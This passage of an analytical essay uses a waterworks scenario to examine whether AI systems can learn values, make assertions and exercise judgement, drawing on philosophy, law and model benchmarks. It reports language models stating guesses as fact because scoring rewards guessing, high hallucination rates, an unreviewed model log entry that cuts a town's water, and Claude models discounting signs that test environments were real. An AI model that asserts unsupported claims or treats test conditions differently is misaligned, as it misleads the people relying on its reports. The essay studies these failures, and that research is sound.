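This assumption is weak because people's mistakes are often systematic. If the manager exaggerates risks every evening, the method treats the exaggeration as a preference and assigns a loss of 100 to a failure. Other researchers have therefore modeled particular biases, such as shortsightedness, and estimated them together with the preferences. Another approach starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit people's actual errors.

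It can also help to know how someone reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. She called for the money if she worked out from the cards that she would probably win, and to flatter Bob if she concluded from his confidence that she would probably lose. But to use this evidence, an observer has to know what the steps in her reasoning represent, which requires further assumptions.

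The simplest method is to ask the manager. This also relies on assumptions about how people's answers relate to what they want, since the manager has to understand the question and answer honestly. The answers may not be stable, because even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the theorem applies to human observers too, so it does not show that people can do something machines can't. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being foolish, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Developers can build similar assumptions into a program. A language model may also learn them from text, because novels, court reports and advice columns are full of people explaining one another's behaviour. Predicting what people would say about the manager's motives is an ordinary prediction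 task, but treating that prediction as the truth about the manager is a further normative assumption. People have to make that assumption, which supports the source claim.

### Reasons that count for and against

Knowing someone's values in one situation may not be enough to predict them in another. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, which PhilPapers' *moral particularism* summarises as the view that a reason for an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the action. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, gives the example of pleasure, which is often good but makes things worse if it comes from watching someone else in pain. Dancy even claims that "every consideration is capable of having its practical polarity reversed by changes in context".

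When a pump at the waterworks is delivering its full flow, that is normally a reason to keep it running. But if a main has burst and the water is flooding a street, the full flow is a reason to stop the pump.

A fixed weighted sum can't represent this. Let *f* be 1 if the pump is delivering its full flow and 0 if it is delivering nothing, and let *b* be 1 if a main has burst and 0 if not. A weighted sum for the value of running the pump has the form

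value = *w*₁*f* + *w*₂*b* + constant

Changing *f* from 0 to 1 always changes the value by *w*₁. That number would have to be positive when the main is intact and negative when it has burst, which is impossible. Changing *w*₂ doesn't help, because it lowers the value of running by the same amount whether or not water is flowing.

The solution is to add an interaction, which is a term that multiplies two features together:

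value = 4*f* − 9*fb*

Full flow now adds 4 to the value when the main is intact and subtracts 5 when it has burst. Learned models can represent many such interactions. In a language model, for example, attention allows one word to change how much another counts. So holism is a good objection to the small pump model, because that model gives each fact a fixed weight, but it doesn't rule out learned models in general.

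Learning the right interactions is harder than representing them. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs, and their values can combine in over a million ways. The waterworks has records of far fewer evenings than that, so a model has to guess how most combinations work from its inductive bias or from what it learned elsewhere.

Dancy's opponents, called generalists, believe that moral thinking depends on having suitable principles. They can accept that reasons change direction, because a principle can include its own exceptions. "Full flow is a reason to run the pump unless a main has burst" is a principle, and so is the formula above. They can also argue that the reversal disappears once the features describe what ultimately matters. On this view, supplying a home with water always counts in favour of running the pump, and flooding one always counts against it. Full flow can count either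 way only because it leads to different results in different circumstances. Pleasure is a harder case for this reply, since people seem to value it for itself. But other considerations seem to have a fixed direction. It is hard to think of a case where an animal's suffering would count in favour of the action that causes it.

The philosopher W. D. Ross held a position between these two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Ross accepted general principles about prima facie duties, which more important duties can override, but didn't think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what a person should do overall. A weighted sum can capture the prima facie duties, but Ross's view of exceptionless principles implies that nobody can write down one set of weights for every case.

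Dancy denies that any set of principles would be enough. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, describes principles as "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need. This resembles premise 3, applied to values instead of facts. It is a bigger problem for a program that follows written rules than for one that learns from cases. If good moral judgement doesn't depend on principles, lacking a complete set of them can't prevent a learned model from having it, so a particularist who thinks that machines can't judge needs another reason.

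### Testing whether a model's valuations shift

Researchers often test a model's evaluations by correlating them with those of experts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Csaszar and colleagues in which language models' evaluations of start-up pitches had a 52% correlation with venture capitalists' assessments. The paper notes that this does not show whether either the models or the investors were right. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the investors agreed with one another.

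A correlation also can't show whether a model changes its valuation when the circumstances change. Suppose some people and a model rate how bad each of four stoppages would be, from 0 to 10.

| Stoppage | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Small pump, spare ready | 1 | 2 |
| Small pump, no spare | 3 | 2 |
| Main pump, spare ready | 6 | 7 |
| Main pump, no spare | 8 | 7 |

The correlation is 0.93 even though the model ignored the spare, because the size of the pump accounts for most of the variation. Comparing the shifts shows the omission, since losing the spare raises the people's rating by 2 each time and the model's by 0.

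The paired questions in the car-wash experiments measure such shifts. The best models responded to a change of circumstances about as well as people did, at least when choosing between two actions. But those questions are mostly about which action will work, so a model could answer them all correctly and still underestimate how much worse it is for a hospital to lose water than for a car park.

To test valuation alone, researchers would have to keep the probability of each outcome the same and change only what is at stake. They would also need pairs of questions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the pump house, to catch models that raise their ratings whenever a question includes something new. Human ratings would be a poor standard for these pairs if people reacted to the irrelevant detail, as they did to their social security numbers.

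Such a test would also depend on whose ratings the researchers used. In *Book review*, which discusses Gans's textbook on the economics of AI, Kasy (2026) argues that economists should pay more attention to conflicts over what algorithms are designed to maximise. Social media companies typically select posts with algorithms designed to maximise engagement and advertising revenue. If this harms democracy or mental health, Kasy suggests, the cause is more likely to be the choice of whose objectives to pursue than poor judgement by engineers. The waterworks could face a similar dispute. A resident who depends on a dialysis machine at home might accept the model's estimate of 0.3 and the arithmetic that follows, but object that a failure should count for far more than 100.

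## Assertion: who stands behind a statement

Once the waterworks has stopped the pump, the log needs an entry explaining why. A person, a simple alarm program or a language model could write "Pump 2: bearing fault, keep off", but it is less clear that all three would be asserting it.

People often say or write sentences without asserting them. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, mention someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" only to test a microphone. A trainer at the waterworks might write "bearing fault" on a whiteboard to show new staff what an entry looks like, and nobody would switch off a pump because of it. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) distinguishes speech acts by their norms, the rules for performing each one properly. Someone who reads a false sentence aloud may break no rule, but someone who asserts a true sentence can still break one, for example by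 not believing it.

When the sensor's software saves "21:14, 2.0", it stores a value that nobody has yet put forward as true. McDonald and Gansky liken the use of data to what lawyers call a representation. In their view, the stored number becomes an assertion when the manager quotes it in a request for a new pump.

How much care an assertion needs depends on the decision it informs. McDonald and Gansky contrast a waiter's advice about the lunch special with a pathologist's advice about treating a disease. They also note that people can't hold a weather service liable for losses from a wrong forecast, but a hospital that uses a digital diagnosis tool can be liable for the result. They attribute the difference to how specifically each system is designed to influence the decision and how directly its makers and operators are connected to the person affected.

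### When an entry leaves the pump house

A log entry can be true as its writers meant it and still mislead readers who don't know what they meant. Suppose mechanics at a waterworks write "no fault" after looking at the outside of a pump for five minutes, and everyone on site knows that's all it means. The waterworks then gives its log to a company that combines records from forty plants to train a fault detector. The company's engineers assume "no fault" means someone opened the pump and found a sound bearing. Their model learns to treat early signs of hidden wear as normal, even though nobody lied or changed the records.

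People at a single site can allow for the quirks of their data because they know about them. McDonald and Gansky warn that this knowledge is often lost for good when data from several places are combined. The mechanics could prevent the mistake by recording how they checked each pump, if the company kept that information with the entries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts extraordinary effort into documenting where its data come from. McDonald and Gansky consider this worth the effort because governments may rebuild their energy economies based on its reports.

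### Knowing it and answering for it

According to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, the basic rule of assertion is that people should assert only what they know. The rule explains why "the bearing is worn, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong, even though both halves could be true. It is strict enough that someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery shouldn't flatly say before the draw that they will lose, because they don't know it, even though it is almost certain. Other philosophers think it is enough for the speaker to believe the statement or to have good reasons for it.

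Robert Brandom emphasises that speakers who assert something commit themselves to defending it against reasonable challenges, and that other people can hold them to that commitment.

| Who writes "bearing fault" | Do they know it? | Can they defend it and answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator who opened the pump and saw the wear | Yes | Yes |
| An operator relying on the doubled reading alone | No, even if the bearing turns out to be worn | Yes, though the defence would be weak |
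| A program that writes the entry whenever the reading passes 1.8 | No | No, though whoever installed it can |
| A language model that has read the sensor data and the maintenance log | Disputed, because it may not have beliefs | It can give reasons and withdraw the entry, but a penalty would mean nothing to it |

The operator who relies on the reading alone breaks Williamson's rule but still makes an assertion, just as liars do. So the program's lack of knowledge doesn't prevent it from asserting. Whether it asserts depends on whether the rule applies to it at all, and the same is true of the language model.

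### Whether language models assert

Williams and Bayne give several reasons for thinking that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots are useful because their answers are often informative, so being informative is arguably part of what those answers are for. Chatbots also ask questions, give warnings and write stories, and people distinguish these from statements of fact. They complain that a chatbot has "hallucinated" when it presents a falsehood as fact, but not when it makes things up in a short story they asked for. When users challenge a chatbot, it can usually explain its answer or take it back.

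One objection is that chatbots have no intentions. Ants that happened to trace a sentence in the sand would assert nothing, because they wouldn't be trying to say anything. Paul Grice's influential account requires even more of speakers, who must intend the hearer to believe something, to recognise this intention, and to have that recognition as part of their reason for believing it. Few people filling in a pump log have all that in mind, and Williams and Bayne accept that accounts of this kind may be too demanding even for ordinary adult conversation.

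There is also some evidence that language models have internal states resembling beliefs. Williams and Bayne cite an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found that patterns in the internal activity of two Llama models tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the agents it deals with can hold it accountable by sanctioning it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first condition. A model trained further to give correct answers may meet it, but in their view still can't be sanctioned.

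As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, people can complain about what a chatbot says and keep track of how credible it is, and training on human feedback may make it responsive to their opinion. But losing credibility is a punishment only if it is bad for the speaker, and a chatbot has no interests that the loss could damage. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong temperatures. It responds to criticism, yet it would be odd to say that it asserts the temperature or that anyone has punished it.

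This is a good argument against treating correction as punishment, but it works only if a speaker must have interests to make an assertion. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever list theories that define assertions by their norms, their effects, their causes or the commitments that come with them. A log entry that convinces the next shift might count as an assertion under a theory based on effects but not under one based on the speaker's intentions. Cappelen and Dever suspect that existing theories are too closely modelled on people.

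Williams and Bayne prefer a category between asserting and not asserting, which they call proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about their day does something like asserting, without fully understanding the word or worrying about a reputation for honesty. Williams and Bayne apply the term to chatbots too, which have some of the abilities that assertion requires and have others only in part. This fits the mixed evidence better than saying simply that chatbots do or don't assert things, but it doesn't identify who should answer for a mistake.

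Other philosophers assign the assertion to someone else. Philip Nickel gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is responsible for the request, even though his daughter makes it. On this view, a chatbot speaks for the company that developed it or the organisation that uses it.

### An entry that nobody checks

At three in the morning, a language model reads the vibration value, which has doubled because the sensor came loose. The model writes "bearing fault, keep off" in the log, and nobody reviews the entry. The morning shift leaves the pump off, the remaining pumps can't meet the morning demand, and part of the town loses its water.

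If language models can't assert, then nobody asserted that the bearing was worn, and the morning shift mistakenly relied on the sentence as if a colleague had stood behind it. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people in ordinary conversation treat a chatbot's output as testimony, although some professionals treat it only as a source to verify. The waterworks could keep the model's entries in a separate column marked "unchecked". But saying that nobody made an assertion doesn't settle who owes the residents an explanation.

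If the model did assert the entry, little changes. The model can withdraw it once someone reports the loose sensor but can't compensate anyone, and the residents will still complain to the waterworks.

If the waterworks counts as the speaker, they have someone to complain to. Green and Michel discuss a similar case, in which a police department implicitly endorses the traffic fines its AI system issues. The waterworks is in much the same position if it decided beforehand to let the model's entries stand. Williams and Bayne object that most conversations with general-purpose chatbots have nobody in the father's role, because no person decided what the chatbot would say. Butlin and Viebahn add that a proxy who reads from a script is a conduit, while one who is free to interpret what the principal thinks makes their own assertions. The pump model's entry was not scripted, since nobody at the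 waterworks had concluded that the bearing was worn.

So the waterworks can be answerable for a statement that no person there knew or even believed. Brandom's account allows for this, because an organisation can undertake to answer for statements it hasn't seen. But the waterworks would have broken Williamson's rule by asserting something it didn't know. When an operator writes the entry, the same person examines the evidence and has to defend the entry. If a model writes it and nobody reviews it, the model examines the evidence but the waterworks has to defend the entry.

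Courts have to decide who is responsible for a chatbot's statements even while philosophers disagree. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot because, as *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) reports, the company had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that the law doesn't treat a chatbot as a speaker, so responsibility for harmful words falls on either the user or the company. The parties often disagree about which. In the Garcia case, the plaintiff blamed the chatbot company Character.AI, which implied in its motion to dismiss that the user was responsible. OpenAI has argued in a defamation case that it isn't responsible for its chatbot's statements.

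Responsibility can also be shared. *Acting with AI* (2026) analyses a case in which lawyers submitted a brief containing citations that ChatGPT had invented. Under the framework it proposes, the developer could be liable for negligent misrepresentation if the interface presented the inventions as retrieved authorities and gave no sign of uncertainty. A court would also ask whether the lawyers had checked a legal database or only asked the model to confirm its own citations. (Some laws go further and require a person to be involved.)

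### Knowing when to say nothing

Regardless of who is responsible for the entry, it should not have claimed a bearing fault on such weak evidence. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that tells a user "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. The model has no basis for the statement, even if the meeting is at three.

Avoiding this takes both calibration and abstention. Calibration means that a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Abstention means declining to answer when confidence is too low. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model may correctly estimate that its best guess has a 30% chance of being right and still state it as fact.

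Suppose a model has to name the cause of each of 100 doubled readings. In 60 cases the log makes the cause fairly clear, and the model is 95% confident and right 57 times. In the other 40 the evidence is thin, and its best guess has a 30% chance of being right. The table compares answering every time with staying silent on those 40. The last column shows the "hallucination rate", explained below.

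| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with −1 for each wrong answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 69 | 31 | 0 | 69 | 38 | 100% |
| Silent when evidence is thin | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 54 | 7% |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing scores 12 points higher, even though it puts 28 more false entries in the log. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most standard tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Developers who optimise for such tests therefore encourage guessing. Human feedback can also encourage it, because raters often prefer confident answers, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out.

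If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a right one earns 1 and silence earns 0, then answering with confidence *p* has an expected score of

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes prompts that tell models they will lose 100 points for a wrong answer, which raises the threshold to about 99%. The right penalty for the waterworks depends on how much harm a false entry would do, so choosing it requires a value judgment.

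Developers can reward a model during training for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### How often leading models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with questions that require factual recall in fields such as law, health and engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as

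wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that half of all its answers were false.

In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose by 4 points.

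Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but it did not guess the least. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of them incorrectly and guessed on roughly two-thirds of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score, 54, even though it answered fewer questions correctly. Its published figures imply that it got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong. A year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro led on accuracy with 53% but had a hallucination rate of 88%.

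These rates are a limited measure of judgement. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, and a well-supported mistake counts the same as a wild guess. The questions also test what a model remembers, while a model at the waterworks would have the maintenance log to consult. That model could also report something short of a diagnosis, such as "Vibration doubled at 21:14, intake cleaned this afternoon, cause not established", which would be useful to the morning shift and fully supported by the evidence.

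### Accuracy without accountability, and the reverse

Even a model that had never written a false entry would have nothing to lose by writing one. A waterworks that accepts full liability for its model gives residents someone to sue, but that doesn't fix the sensor. Liability may give the manager a reason to buy a better model or check its entries, so accountability can lead to accuracy but can't replace it.

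The guessing rates support the present-day claim, but only for some models. If a model guesses on half or more of the questions it can't answer, letting it write unreviewed entries would be reckless unless tests on real logs showed that it did much better there. The low rates for the Gemini 4 models are evidence against any general claim that today's systems can't recognise when they don't know the answer.

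If no machine could ever have interests of its own, accountability would support the in-principle claim, though only for assertion. Butlin and Viebahn's argument concerns the systems that exist now, so it supports a narrower conclusion, that for now a person or an organisation has to answer for what the model writes. The model could still write every entry in the log. Accountability also bears on the source claim, because those who will have to answer for a false entry have good reason to decide how sure the model must be before it writes an entry.

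## Judgement: whether machines can have it

A waterworks can require strong evidence before anyone, human or machine, logs a bearing fault. Someone still has to decide whether a doubled sensor reading and a rattling noise are strong evidence. The manager could add a rule that two independent signs are enough, but then someone has to decide whether the reading and the noise are independent, because a loose sensor bracket could cause both.

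### Kant's regress

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that applying any rule requires judgement, the ability to recognise that a case falls under the rule. If recognising this always took a further rule, a person would have to apply that rule too, which would take another, and so on without end. Yet people do apply rules, so at some point they must recognise that a case fits without a further rule. Kant thought that people could improve their judgement with practice, but that nobody could teach it as a set of instructions. A doctor, for example, may know every rule of medicine and still not see which one fits the patient.

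The regress supports the in-principle claim only if we also assume that computers do nothing but follow rules. On this view, a computer can never judge how to apply a rule, and anything that looks like judgement in a program is the stored judgement of the people who wrote it. This goes further than premise 3, because even a complete list of the relevant facts would still need someone to apply it.

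The added premise confuses two ways of following a rule. An operator follows a rule by reading it, understanding it and deciding what it requires, whereas a processor carries out an instruction because of how its circuits are wired. The processor doesn't interpret the instruction, so it needs no further instruction about how to do so. If the regress applied to processors, a pocket calculator couldn't add.

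A defender could answer that adding is easy to automate because somebody has already turned the problem into numbers. In a program with hand-written rules, a programmer has to decide beforehand what counts as a fault. But a trained network computes a label from readings and log entries through a huge number of multiplications and additions, none of which is a rule about pumps. One could call the whole computation a single enormous rule, but one could say the same of the operator's brain if it obeys physical laws. Kant also thought that examples sharpen judgement, and a network's training consists largely of examples.

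The regress shows that judgement isn't a matter of consulting rules, as does Dreyfus's objection to Minsky's frames. But the regress doesn't show whether trained networks have judgement. A thermostat switches on the heating without consulting a rule, and nobody thinks it judges the room to be cold, so something else must distinguish a judgement from a mere reaction.

### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith proposed an answer in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. The abstract of his talk *Reckoning and Judgment* describes reckoning as the calculative rationality at which computers excel. The book defines judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" that is appropriate to the situation. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell,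 explains that by "dispassionate" Smith meant fair and open-minded, not indifferent.

Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes the book's more detailed account, in which a being with judgement knows the difference between how things appear and how they are. It also defers to the world, treating its representation of a thing as wrong when the two don't match. For example, an operator who logs a bearing fault, then opens the pump and finds the bearing sound, corrects the log.

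In Smith's example, someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the trickster's stick. A person might also miss the swap, but Smith argues that the computer could not have noticed it, because it has no means of distinguishing the particular stick its user had in mind from whatever is in the slot.

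This is a fair description of a simple copying program, but a language model working as an agent can do more. If its instructions mention that someone may swap the stick, it can compare serial numbers before copying and report a mismatch. It can also write sensibly about the difference between a vibration reading and the vibration itself, and ask someone to check whether the sensor is loose. These abilities come in degrees, and researchers can test them.

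Smith also required the system to care whether it is right. He wrote that computers represent the world in ways that matter to people but not to the computers themselves: "They don't give a damn." The philosopher John Haugeland had made the same complaint in almost the same words decades earlier. Haugeland held that someone who understands a subject is committed to getting it right, and treats an impossible result as a problem to resolve.

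This is the best part of the argument, because caring has practical effects. An operator who cares whether the town has water may keep looking after completing the checklist and find a cause that nobody thought to list. A system that merely processes representations has no reason to go on when its procedure ends. In the SaliTrap test, GLM-5.1 did something like reckoning in Smith's sense when it pointed out that a task was impossible but did the calculation anyway.

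But Smith's conclusion was narrower than the claim that machines cannot have judgement even in principle. He argued that neither existing methods nor any proposal he knew of would produce genuine intelligence, and he expected people to live one day alongside "synthetic intelligent creatures". The in-principle claim also requires that nothing could ever matter to any machine. Mitchell thinks it is still true that no approach to AI has begun to address judgement. She also believes that chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake, but presents this as her own view.

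Mitchell gives another reason for doubt. Smith held that dividing the world into objects takes intelligence. Whether a rock in the sea counts as an island, for example, depends on how much detail one includes. Mitchell thinks language models didn't have to do this, because human text already contains the divisions. That supports the source claim, though children also get most of their categories from the people who teach them to speak. Mitchell's point also applies less to models such as SensorFM, which learned from raw sensor recordings.

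Keer finds it hard to tell where Smith is describing a specific mechanism and where he is sketching something for a future theory to explain. Smith uses "judgement" for everything from telling two USB sticks apart to wisdom and even virtue. A machine could have some of these abilities without the rest, so there may be no single answer to whether it has judgement.

### Three meanings of caring

The argument now depends on what it means to care whether one is right. The phrase has at least three possible meanings, and they lead to different conclusions.

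| To care is to... | Whether current language models do | What follows for the in-principle claim |
|---|---|---|
| feel concern | Unknown, because nobody has a reliable test | It stands only if machines can't have feelings |
| have something to lose | Probably not | It stands only if nobody could build a machine with something to lose |
| act as a concerned person would | Partly, and unevenly | Nothing known rules out such a machine |

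Defining caring as a feeling makes the argument hard to refute, but also weakens its connection to good decisions. A surgeon at the end of a long shift may feel nothing and still judge correctly that a patient needs an operation. Smith could reply that the surgeon is still committed to the patient. This is plausible, but it implies that good judgement depends on commitment and doesn't require feeling.

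The requirement of having something to lose is closer to the argument that only living things can have goals of their own. Yet people often judge worse when they have a lot at stake. Courts don't allow judges to hear cases in which they have a financial interest, because judges should care about deciding correctly and not about who wins. So judgement doesn't require a stake in the outcome. Smith could say that the relevant stake is in getting the decision right, as when a judge's self-respect or reputation depends on it. But it isn't clear that a judge with no reputation to protect would decide cases any worse.

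If caring is a matter of conduct, researchers can observe it by checking whether a model looks for a loose sensor without a reminder, withdraws an earlier entry that nobody had questioned, or rejects a convenient answer when new evidence counts against it. In the cybersecurity tests, Claude models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. This is evidence that they failed by this standard, but not that every machine must fail.

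If a system behaved well throughout, Smith would probably reply that this proves little in situations like its training examples, because reckoning can reproduce good conduct wherever human judgement has shaped those examples. The difference between reckoning and judgement should appear in a situation unlike any of them. Mitchell compares such situations to the world outside a museum in a children's book. The museum claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but when the Muppet Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else", he finds himself outside. Mitchell believes that AI can't yet deal reliably with these unfamiliar situations.

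The reply is reasonable, and it implies a prediction that tests could refute. If a system also behaved well in every unfamiliar situation anyone could devise, Smith could accept that it judges, since his account doesn't reserve judgement for humans. Or he could insist that it is still reckoning because nothing matters to it. If he insisted on that, "judgement" would no longer describe anything about how well the system runs the waterworks' pumps. The distinction might still affect whether people should blame the system for its mistakes or whether they owe it any consideration.

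Smith wrote that he was terrified both that people would rely on reckoning where a situation requires judgement and that admiration for reckoning would lower what they expect of human thought. These are good warnings, but he didn't explain how to tell which tasks require judgement. He also described judgement as a standard to which human thinking "should aspire", and people often fall short of it, so a fair comparison would be between what machines do and what people actually do.

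### No vehicles in the park

The law is useful for that comparison because it consists largely of written rules and records of how people applied them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. As *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) explains, Hart held that words have a settled core of meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of disputed cases. A car is in the core of "vehicle", so the ban applies. Bicycles, roller skates and pushchairs are in the penumbra, where the wording alone doesn't settle whether the ban applies. As decisions about particular cases accumulate, people can predict later decisions by comparing new cases with the precedents.

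An ambulance falls within the core meaning of "vehicle", but few people would want a rule against vehicles to keep it out of the park if someone had collapsed by the pond. Applying the rule can therefore require judgement about whether it covers a case, as with roller skates, or about whether something else matters more, as with the ambulance. A fact such as an emergency can change what counts as a reason, much as holists about reasons believe.

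According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a US federal appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, though the case was decided on another issue. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models' answers to such questions correlate to some extent with people's and depend less on the prompt's wording than smaller models' answers do. But even leading models sometimes give an implausible answer when they have to choose yes or no.

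Some laws explicitly require judgement. Drivers, for example, generally have to take reasonable care. The law treats "reasonable" as a standard, meaning that deciding what satisfies it takes more than finding an explicit feature. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) tests chatbots on what is reasonable. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) summarises the results as close to human judgements in some areas, with worrying trends in others.

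Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) presents a legal version of the in-principle claim, defended by the law professor Eric Alston and the MIT researcher William Lehr. They argue that an algorithm can weigh evidence only if somebody has fixed the relevant values in advance, and that in hard cases, fixing those values is what the court has to do. A case can be hard because technology has created a situation the law wasn't designed for, because the facts don't settle which side of a legal line it falls on, or because the competing interests have no common measure. They think the argument will hold however capable AI becomes.

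But judges bring values they formed earlier to a hard case, and use them to reach a decision that nobody had reached before. A model can also apply what it learned in training to a new conflict, and may reach an answer its developers didn't have in mind. Alston and Lehr are more convincing about authority. They point out that an AI judge would move political choices from the courtroom to the people who design and govern the system. This is a good reason to care who makes the decision, even if a model would decide well.

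### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges and with law students. GPT-4o had to uphold or reverse a lower court's decision in a simulated war crimes appeal, based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers used four versions of the appeal, varying whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

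Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not, as had been the case with the students. The professional judges had followed precedent less and responded to how the defendant came across. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who sticks to the legal rules. They tried to change this by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and by telling it to consider sympathy. Some of its responses acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

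Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used an experiment that Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had conducted with 61 federal judges. Each judge had 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit over a car accident, and had to work out whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska applied. The materials varied three things:

- whether the court was in Wyoming, which has a clear rule that the law of the place of the accident applies, or in South Dakota, which has a more flexible standard
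- which of the two states was the scene of the accident and which was home to both people involved
- whether the person suing or the person they sued was more sympathetic

Klerman and Spamann found that the judges followed the law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard. Sympathy had no detectable effect. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the overall results for the judges and for the models in the follow-up.

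| | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Posner and Saran see the judges' departures from the law as a strength, because people can set a rule aside when it would lead to a bad result. In a 2026 lecture on both experiments, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" His argument was that experienced judges are better than students, so a model that decides like a student is probably a worse judge.

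This inference is weak. Judges may be better than students overall and still be worse in some respects. In the car accident case, choosing between the two states at random would have followed the law about half the time, and the judges did barely better than that. Sympathy had no effect on the judges, so it can't explain their departures from the law. Some of them may have used the discretion that a flexible standard allows, and in those cases "following the law" is a questionable measure of success. But Wyoming's rule was clear, and nearly a quarter of the decisions under it were still wrong, so a litigant there would have good reason to prefer GPT-5. The judges also made occasional factual and legal errors.

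The war crimes case is harder to assess. If the sympathetic facts had no bearing on whether the lower court had decided correctly, GPT-4o was right to ignore them and the judges were biased. If those facts should have counted, GPT-4o failed to weigh the case. The experiment shows that sympathy influenced the judges, but it doesn't show whether it should have. Testing judgement in court would require pairs of cases like the paired car-wash questions.

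### Balancing the rule and the case

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the conflict between following a rule and doing justice in the case at hand. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the law when told to decide by what was just, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would decide made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

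The models could therefore respond to either law or justice, and the instruction determined which. This is worse than strictness, because a conflict between the two calls for giving some weight to both. Like the car-wash mistakes, it is a failure of weighting. However, all three models date from 2024 or 2025.

Newer models did much better in Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, which uses 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. Lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One was what the court had decided. Another applied the statute rigidly and ignored the circumstances, and the third relied on grounds that the law didn't support. The researchers gave each model the evidence, the possible statutes and comparable precedents, then determined which of the three judgments its own outcome was closest to. They also calculated

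polarity = (rigid − unsupported) / (rigid + unsupported)

where the terms are the numbers of cases in which the model came closest to the rigid and the unsupported judgment. A polarity of 1 means that every miss was too rigid, and −1 means that every miss relied on unsupported grounds. The table converts their percentages into numbers of cases, out of the 128 they used for evaluation.

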